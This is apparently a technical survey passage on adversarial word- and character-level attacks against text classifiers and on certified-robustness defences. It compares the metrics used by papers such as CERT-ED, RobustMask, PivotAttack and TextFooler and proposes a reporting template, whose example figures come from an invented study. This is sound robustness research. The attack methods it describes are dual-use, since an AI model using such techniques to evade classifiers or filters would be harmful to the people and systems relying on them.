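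### Counting the texts inside the region

A Hamming radius of 6 and a Levenshtein radius of 6 are different guarantees, because the first covers only replacements. To compare the two, Huang and colleagues use certified cardinality, the number of different texts inside the guaranteed region. For a Hamming radius r, a text of L words and a vocabulary of V words, this is

sum over i from 0 to r of C(L, i) × (V − 1)^i

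They use a vocabulary of 50,265. With L = 38, the sum is about 1.8 trillion texts (10^12.25) for r = 2 and 1.9 million for r = 1. A Levenshtein radius of 1 would add about 2 million texts with an inserted word and up to 38 with a deleted one, roughly doubling the total.

The next table compares CERT-ED with RanMASK, an earlier defence that replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. The RanMASK counts are exact, but the CERT-ED counts are lower bounds, typically about a tenth of the true counts.

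| Dataset | RanMASK: median Hamming radius | RanMASK: median cardinality | CERT-ED: median Levenshtein radius | CERT-ED: median cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2 | 10^12.3 | 2 | 10^12.7 |
| IMDB | 2 | 10^14.0 | 2 | 10^14.5 |
| SpamAssassin | 6 | 10^37.5 | 6 | 10^38.7 |
| LUN | 6 | 10^34.5 | 6 | 10^37.9 |
| SatNews | 7 | 10^47.1 | 8 | 10^54.8 |

CERT-ED's guarantee contains more texts on every dataset, even where the median radii are equal. This number of texts, the cardinality, is useful for comparing two methods on the same texts, but much less useful across datasets because it grows with text length. For example, AG News has the largest guarantee as a fraction of the text but the smallest by cardinality.

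Measuring a guarantee by the number of texts it covers also makes modest gains look enormous. *AdaptDel* reports an improvement in median cardinality of up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 228-word text, allowing one more edit multiplies the number of texts covered by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to about five edits.

The count also depends on the size of the vocabulary, which is arbitrary. With 5,000 words instead of 50,265, the AG News figure would fall from 10^12.25 to 10^10.24, even with the same classifier and radius. Nearly all of the texts counted are nonsense that few attackers would send, such as "The plot is parliament but the acting shines".

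Some texts within the radius should have a different label. If a model labels "The acting was dull" negative with a radius of 1, the guarantee also covers "The acting was superb", so the model must also label that sentence negative, which is wrong. For very short reviews, a larger radius can therefore be a fault.

### Guarantees based on masking

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, mask random words, have a language model fill the gaps, and take a vote over the results. If k of the L words stay visible and an attacker replaces d words, the probability that at least one replacement stays visible is

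Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

The correct label's share can fall by at most βΔ, where β is the probability that the classifier chooses that label for the original text when at least one of the d positions is visible. The label is safe if its share stays above one half. For long texts, Δ is close to 1 − m^d, where m is the share of words masked, so masking has nearly the same ceiling as deletion. At a 90% masking rate, the ceiling is 6 replacements for long texts and 5 for a 38-word text.

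On AG News, MaskPure had a median radius of 1 at masking rates up to 50%, and 2 at 60% and 70%. Gietz and Kalita don't calculate β exactly but assume it equals the label's overall share of the vote. If the attacker replaces the words that best support the label, β could be higher than that and the true radius smaller. Setting β to 1 is safe but gives smaller radii. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, also states its radius as a number of replaced tokens.

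Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, state their limit as a fraction. Their method guarantees that no document outside the top K search results can enter them after an attacker replaces up to R of its words. They define the radius as the largest safe value of R/L, where L is the document's length in words, and also report the mean of R. They use a masking rate rather than a fixed number of masked words because texts vary in length.

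Their main result is that the method certifies more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. Passages in their main dataset, MS MARCO, average 58 words, so 30% is about 17 words. This guarantee is far larger than any of the medians above, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

The first is the estimate of β, which here is the average relevance score of the attacked document when some of its changed words are visible. The algorithm estimates it from the unaltered document, but an attacker would choose words that raise the score. If β is set to 1, 90% of the words are masked and 17 of 58 are replaced, the document ranked Kth would have to outscore the next one by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the guarantee to hold.

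The printed bound also multiplies βΔ by 1/C(L, k), the probability of one particular mask. Δ already covers all the relevant masks, so the extra factor doesn't belong, and *MaskPure* doesn't have it. For a 58-word passage with 6 words visible, it makes the bound about 40 million times smaller. Almost any lead over the next document would count as safe, however many words the attacker replaced. If the software used the printed formula, the reported radii are much too large.

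### Character edits

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that produces a guarantee without random copies. It calculates G, the most that one character edit can change the gap between the scores of two labels. If the correct label leads another by g, closing the gap takes at least g/G edits. The radius is the smallest value of g/G over the other labels, rounded down.

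The method needs only one run of the model, and its result is certain instead of 95% likely. But it works only for a simple convolutional network trained to keep G at or below 1. The most accurate version on AG News classified 74.80% of texts correctly. Its verified accuracy, the share of all texts that it classified correctly and would provably still classify correctly after the edits, was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two.

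AG News texts are roughly 240 characters long, so two character edits are less than 1% of the text. A word-level guarantee can also cover character edits. Changing one character alters one word or, at most, splits a word or joins two, which counts as two word edits. CERT-ED's radius of 2 on at least half of AG News texts therefore covers any one-character edit and is a considerably stronger result than LipsLev's 38.80%. The reverse doesn't hold, because replacing one word can take a dozen character edits.

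Short texts were harder to verify. On AG News, texts that LipsLev verified at one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. Checking every one-character edit showed a similar difference (248 and 221), so the difference comes at least partly from the classifier, not just from a loose bound.

### Bracketing the true success curve

The measured success curve is a lower bound on the true curve. Guarantees give an upper bound, because at any edit limit the true success rate can't exceed the share of texts without a guarantee. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report both bounds for the same model, using the character-editing attack Charmer for the lower one. The table converts their AG News results into attack success rates.

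| Edit limit (characters) | Found by Charmer | True rate, by exhaustive search | Highest rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 17.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 37.9% | not run | 81.4% |

At one edit, Charmer missed almost nothing, while the guarantee's bound was far from the true rate. The true rate at two edits is therefore probably much closer to 38% than to 81%, although two edits are harder to search. The range was far narrower on Fake News, where one version of the model had an accuracy between 75.3% and 79.3% at two edits, but that test used only 50 texts.

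A bracket is valid only if the guarantee covers every edit the attack can make, up to the same limit. If the guarantee covers more, the bracket is still valid but wider than necessary. For example, a guarantee against any replacement word also covers attacks that use only synonyms.

Huang and colleagues' attack results can't provide an upper bound on accuracy to pair with CERT-ED's certified lower bound. On AG News at a 90% deletion rate, the median certified radius was three edits. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 56.1%, but it had no edit limit, and some of its successes may have needed ten edits. If the paper reported the edit count of each success, readers could count those that needed three or fewer. The attacks were also run against a vote of only 100 copies, compared with 4,000 for the certificates, so they weren't testing quite the same model.

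*RobustMask* has a less obvious mismatch between its guarantee and several of its test attacks. These attacks insert a short phrase at the start of a document and cut the same number of words from the end to imitate replacement. For a two-word phrase, this is at most four edits by Levenshtein distance. But the guarantee uses Hamming distance, which counts nearly every word as changed, so it doesn't cover these attacks. One of them inserts the search query itself, and masking 90% of the words cut its success rate from 92.9% to 11.9% in tests, but the guarantee doesn't imply that result.

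Some guarantees don't convert into edits. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion separately, partly through distances between the vectors that represent words. According to Huang and colleagues, these certificates imply an edit radius of zero for any text longer than two words.

Readers can easily convert a count guarantee into a fraction if the paper gives each text's radius and length. A text with radius r is safe under any percentage limit that allows at most r edits. With a radius of 6, a 100-word text is safe at a 5% limit, which allows five edits. A 200-word text with the same radius has no guarantee at that limit, because it allows ten edits.

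## Comparing published results and reporting new ones

Two papers from 2026 tested LeapAttack, an older attack, against BERT on MR sentences with 100 queries per text. Guo and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 93.6% of texts and changed an average of 17.0% of the words. Liang and colleagues reported 37.6% and 5.0%.

The most likely reason is an edit limit. Liang and colleagues give their attack, PivotAttack, a limit that starts at 10% of the words. They seem to have applied a similar limit to the other attacks, because every attack in their MR results changed between 4.2% and 7.0% of the words on average. That is about one word in an 18-word sentence, the most a 10% limit allows. Guo and colleagues state no edit limit, so their figures include successes that took much larger changes. The two teams may also have used differently trained versions of BERT, but that seems unlikely to explain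 a gap of 56 percentage points.

### A procedure for comparing two papers

Before ranking attacks from different papers, a reader can work through these steps:

1. Check that both papers attacked the same model on the same texts, cut to the same length. If the original accuracies differ, so do the models or the texts.
2. Find out how each paper counts an edit and which words it divides by.
3. Find the edit limit, its rounding rule and whether it applied to every attack.
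4. Find the query limit.
5. Find out whether each success rate counts texts the model already got wrong, and whether each average edit size covers only successful attacks.
6. Compare the checks on meaning and grammar.
7. Convert a count into a fraction, or the reverse, only with the edit count and length of each text.
8. Rank the attacks only if one is at least as good on success rate, edit size and queries, and better on at least one of them.

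If the papers differ on any of the first six steps, their results usually can't be used to rank the attacks. The exception is when the differences put the apparent winner at a disadvantage. An attack that succeeds on more of the same texts despite a lower edit limit, fewer queries and stricter checks is the stronger attack.

### PivotAttack against LimeAttack

Attacks from the same paper are easier to compare, because the model, texts and query limit usually match. In the MR comparison described earlier, where PivotAttack succeeded more often than LimeAttack but changed more of the words, Liang and colleagues ran both attacks on WordCNN, a small convolutional network, with 100 queries per text. Neither attack dominates there. (LimeAttack had led in its own paper's tests: *LimeAttack* (2023) reports the highest success rate among the attacks it compared under a very low query limit.)

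Liang and colleagues ran the two attacks on eight models and five datasets. The table shows the number of models on which PivotAttack both succeeded more often and changed a smaller share of the words.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | PivotAttack better on both |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8 | 0 of 8 models |
| MR | 18 | 1 of 8 |
| Amazon | 79 | 7 of 8 |
| Yelp | 133 | 8 of 8 |
| Yahoo | 151 | 7 of 8 |

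PivotAttack has a clear advantage on the longer texts. On the two sets of film-review sentences, it broke more texts in all 16 comparisons but changed a larger share of the words in 15 of them. The larger share may be because the extra sentences it broke were harder, but the paper gives only averages, so readers can't check.

The success rates are a problem at step 5 because Liang and colleagues define the rate as the share of examples misclassified, without stating whether the model's original mistakes count. Gemma 3, a language model with one billion parameters, got 80.4% of the Yahoo questions wrong before any attack. PivotAttack's success rate there was 88.7% and LimeAttack's was 84.1%. If those figures include the original mistakes, PivotAttack flipped 42% of the answers that Gemma 3 had right and LimeAttack flipped 19%, a much larger difference than the one between the published rates.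 In all 40 combinations of model and dataset, every attack's success rate is above the model's original error rate. This is consistent with the original mistakes being counted but doesn't prove it, since a weak model's correct answers may also be easy to flip.

### What other 2026 papers report

The table below compares the results in the PivotAttack paper with those in the papers on LBA, the label-only attack by Guo and colleagues, and two other attacks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network built on BERT and trained to suggest replacement tokens that lower the attacked model's confidence in the correct label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduces GAversary, a genetic algorithm that chooses replacements to fit the surrounding words.

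| Attack | Edit limit | Average percentage changed | Average number of edits | Success at each edit limit | Results by length within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | Starts at 10%; ceiling not stated | Yes | No | No, only at each query limit | No |
| LBA | None stated | Yes | No | In part | No |
| RL-ATTACK | 3 tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| GAversary | None stated | Yes | No | No | No |

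Guo and colleagues' tests probably avoid a common problem, in which each attack's average covers different texts. The five label-only attacks they compare all use the same procedure to find a first adversarial text, so they have the same success rate at each query limit. Against BERT on MR with 100 queries, each of the five succeeded on 93.6% of texts. LBA changed an average of 12.4% of the words, compared with 16.2% for the next best attack, so it is the best attack in that test.

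For the same dataset, type of model and query limit, PivotAttack had a 47.5% success rate with 5.9% of the words changed. These figures can't be used to rank LBA and PivotAttack, because LeapAttack's results differ greatly between the two sets of tests.

A plot in the appendix by Guo and colleagues could narrow the gap. It shows the share of adversarial texts with at most a given percentage of words changed, so each curve covers successes only. Multiplying by the attack success rate turns it into an ordinary success curve:

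success rate at limit r = overall success rate × share of adversarial texts with ρ ≤ r

With 50 queries, LBA succeeded on 90.7% of MR texts. If 40% of its adversarial texts had at most 10% of their words changed, its success rate at a 10% limit would be at least 36%. The rate could be higher, because LBA might find smaller edits if it were held to that limit. Comparing it with PivotAttack would still require the same version of BERT and the same texts.

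RL-ATTACK has a problem at step 2 because Chen and colleagues probably divided the number of edits by the combined length of the premise and hypothesis, although the attack changed only the hypothesis. On SNLI, RL-ATTACK lowered accuracy to 2.0% while changing 5.1% of the text, compared with 4.0% and 18.5% for TextFooler, which also changed only the hypothesis. One edit to an 8-word hypothesis already changes 12.5% of it, and an average of 5.1% requires texts of about 20 tokens or more.

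TextFooler's 18.5% makes more sense as a share of the hypothesis alone, where it comes to about 1.5 words. Those 1.5 words would be about 7% of 20 words, the average length Liang and colleagues give for SNLI, so most of the apparent difference in edit size may come from the denominator. The same check fails on one part of MNLI, a similar dataset, where RL-ATTACK changed an average of 3.2%. Changing even one token at that rate would require a text of at least 31 tokens, but Liang and colleagues list an average length of 11 for MNLI.

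GAversary's results show another trade-off, between success rate and the share of words changed. On MR, it cut WordCNN's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% (a 92% success rate) and changed 21.4% of the words, while an older attack, BAE, cut accuracy to 27.6% (a 64% success rate) and changed 12.9%. If these averages cover only successes, and GAversary broke every text that BAE broke while changing the same share of words, then it must have changed about 41% of the words in the texts that only it broke, or eight words in a 20-word sentence. That seems high, so GAversary probably also made larger edits than BAE to the texts that both broke. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and recommend the attack for tests where exposing weaknesses matters more than staying close to the original.

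### Why matching the edit size isn't enough

GAversary also does not restrict part of speech or similarity of meaning. An attack that may use almost any word usually needs fewer edits than one restricted to close synonyms, so the same edit limit can be much harder to meet for one attack than for another.

In 2020, Morris and colleagues measured how much an attack's constraints affect its success rate. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic attack. TextFooler also accepted looser synonyms, requiring a similarity of only 0.5 between the vectors of the old and new words, while the genetic attack required 0.75. Its higher success rate therefore did not necessarily mean that it had the better search.

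Morris and colleagues ran both searches under two sets of checks to separate the two explanations. The looser set was TextFooler's own. The stricter set raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, measured by a BERT-based encoder. It also used a grammar checker to reject changes that introduced errors.

Both similarity thresholds were based on human ratings. For the sentence threshold, raters judged texts generated at five settings from 0.95 to 0.99, with 100 texts per setting and ten ratings per text. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

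The main comparison used BERT and 1,000 MR texts.

| Checks | Search | Attack success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often under both sets of checks, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser standards. With 1,000 texts, the 3.9-point difference under TextFooler's checks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.4-point difference under the stricter checks could easily be. The genetic search also used at least 40 times as many queries, so neither search is better overall if the number of queries matters.

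Yoo and colleagues later compared search methods with the checks held fixed, using 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source. The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's search in 14 of them. Beam search that kept eight versions of the text at each step matched or beat the genetic search in 14 of the 15.

The checks had a far larger effect than the choice of search. With TextFooler's search, the stricter checks lowered success rates on five datasets from 85–95% to 5–15%. (For MR, Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's original success rate as 86.6% in this comparison and 91.1% in the other, without explaining the difference.) The word-similarity threshold had the largest effect. On Yelp, the success rate was 5.3% with all the checks. Removing one check at a time raised it to 74.6% without the word threshold, 22.9% without the sentence threshold, and 5.8% without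 the grammar check.

The edit size doesn't show how well an attack preserves meaning. One of TextFooler's original attacks turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which counts as three replacements, just as three close synonyms would. With stricter checks on replacements, raters' average agreement that MR texts had kept their meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5. A paper that uses the same edit limit as another but a looser word threshold can therefore report a large improvement without a better search.

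### A reporting template

The template below is filled in with details from an invented study of a greedy word-replacement attack. Items marked "Recommended" are those that papers on these attacks rarely include.

| Item | Entry for the invented study | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model and texts | BERT sentiment classifier; 1,000 film reviews, 900 classified correctly; no text cut short | Common, except for truncation |
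| Definitions | Levenshtein distance in words separated by spaces, with capitals and punctuation kept; fraction of all words in the original | Some papers print a formula; full definition recommended |
| Checks on meaning | Word similarity of at least 0.8; same part of speech; raters gave 176 of 200 sampled adversarial texts the original label | Automatic checks common; human checks less so |
| Edit limit | 5 words or 10% of the text, whichever is larger; percentage rounded down | One unit common; both units and rounding recommended |
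| Queries | At most 20 per word; median of 410 used; 9 attacks ran out | Limit and average common; number that ran out recommended |
| Text length | 10 to 300 words; median 92; middle half from 38 to 190 | Average common; Yoo and colleagues plot the distribution |
| Outcomes | 675 successes, 225 failures, 100 skipped; success rate 75%; accuracy under attack 22.5% | TextAttack prints all of these |
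| Median edit size, counting failures | 5 words; 6.3% | Recommended |
| Success curves and length groups | See the next table | Recommended |
| Results for each text | A file with k, L, outcome and queries used for every text | Recommended |

The next table gives points from both success curves, for each length group and for all 900 texts.

| Length (words) | Texts | 1 edit | 3 edits | 5 edits | 2% of words | 5% of words | 10% of words |
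|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 300 | 30% | 60% | 75% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| 50–149 | 300 | 15% | 40% | 55% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 150–300 | 300 | 5% | 20% | 35% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 900 | 17% | 40% | 55% | 17% | 43% | 65% |

With a limit of five edits, the attack breaks more than twice as many short texts as long ones, but with a 10% limit, it breaks far more long texts than short ones. Readers couldn't see this reversal in a paper that reported only the bottom row or only one half of the table.

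The edit limit is the larger of a number and a percentage, so the curves are reliable up to five edits and 10% of the words, except for the nine attacks that ran out of queries. Those nine could make a point on the bottom row too low by at most 1 percentage point. For a failed attack, the file should record how many edits the search allowed, since "more than 5" and "more than 30" are different results.

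### What full reporting costs

Reporting all this need not take much space or money, even for a large study. Liang and colleagues tested eight attacks on eight models and five datasets, which makes 320 combinations. The paper could print curves for its main results alone, since 320 pairs would be too many to read, and provide a data file covering every combination. With 1,000 texts per combination, the file would have 320,000 short rows, which is small by current standards.

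Researchers can compute the edit counts and lengths without further queries, because they already have the original and altered texts. The file doesn't have to include the texts, which helps when they are private or under copyright. The objection is stronger for attacks that plan their edits around the limit, because accurate curves for those attacks require more runs. A researcher could run them at three or four limits and mark the rest of the curve as a lower bound.

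Human checks are the expensive part. Morris and colleagues paid raters 6 cents for each judgement of whether a text had kept its meaning. At that rate, ten judgements on each of 100 texts cost $60, and covering all 320 combinations would cost $19,200, so it is reasonable to check only the main results this way. If time or money is short, the per-text file should come first, since other researchers can use it to draw both curves, choose their own length groups and calculate the averages they need.
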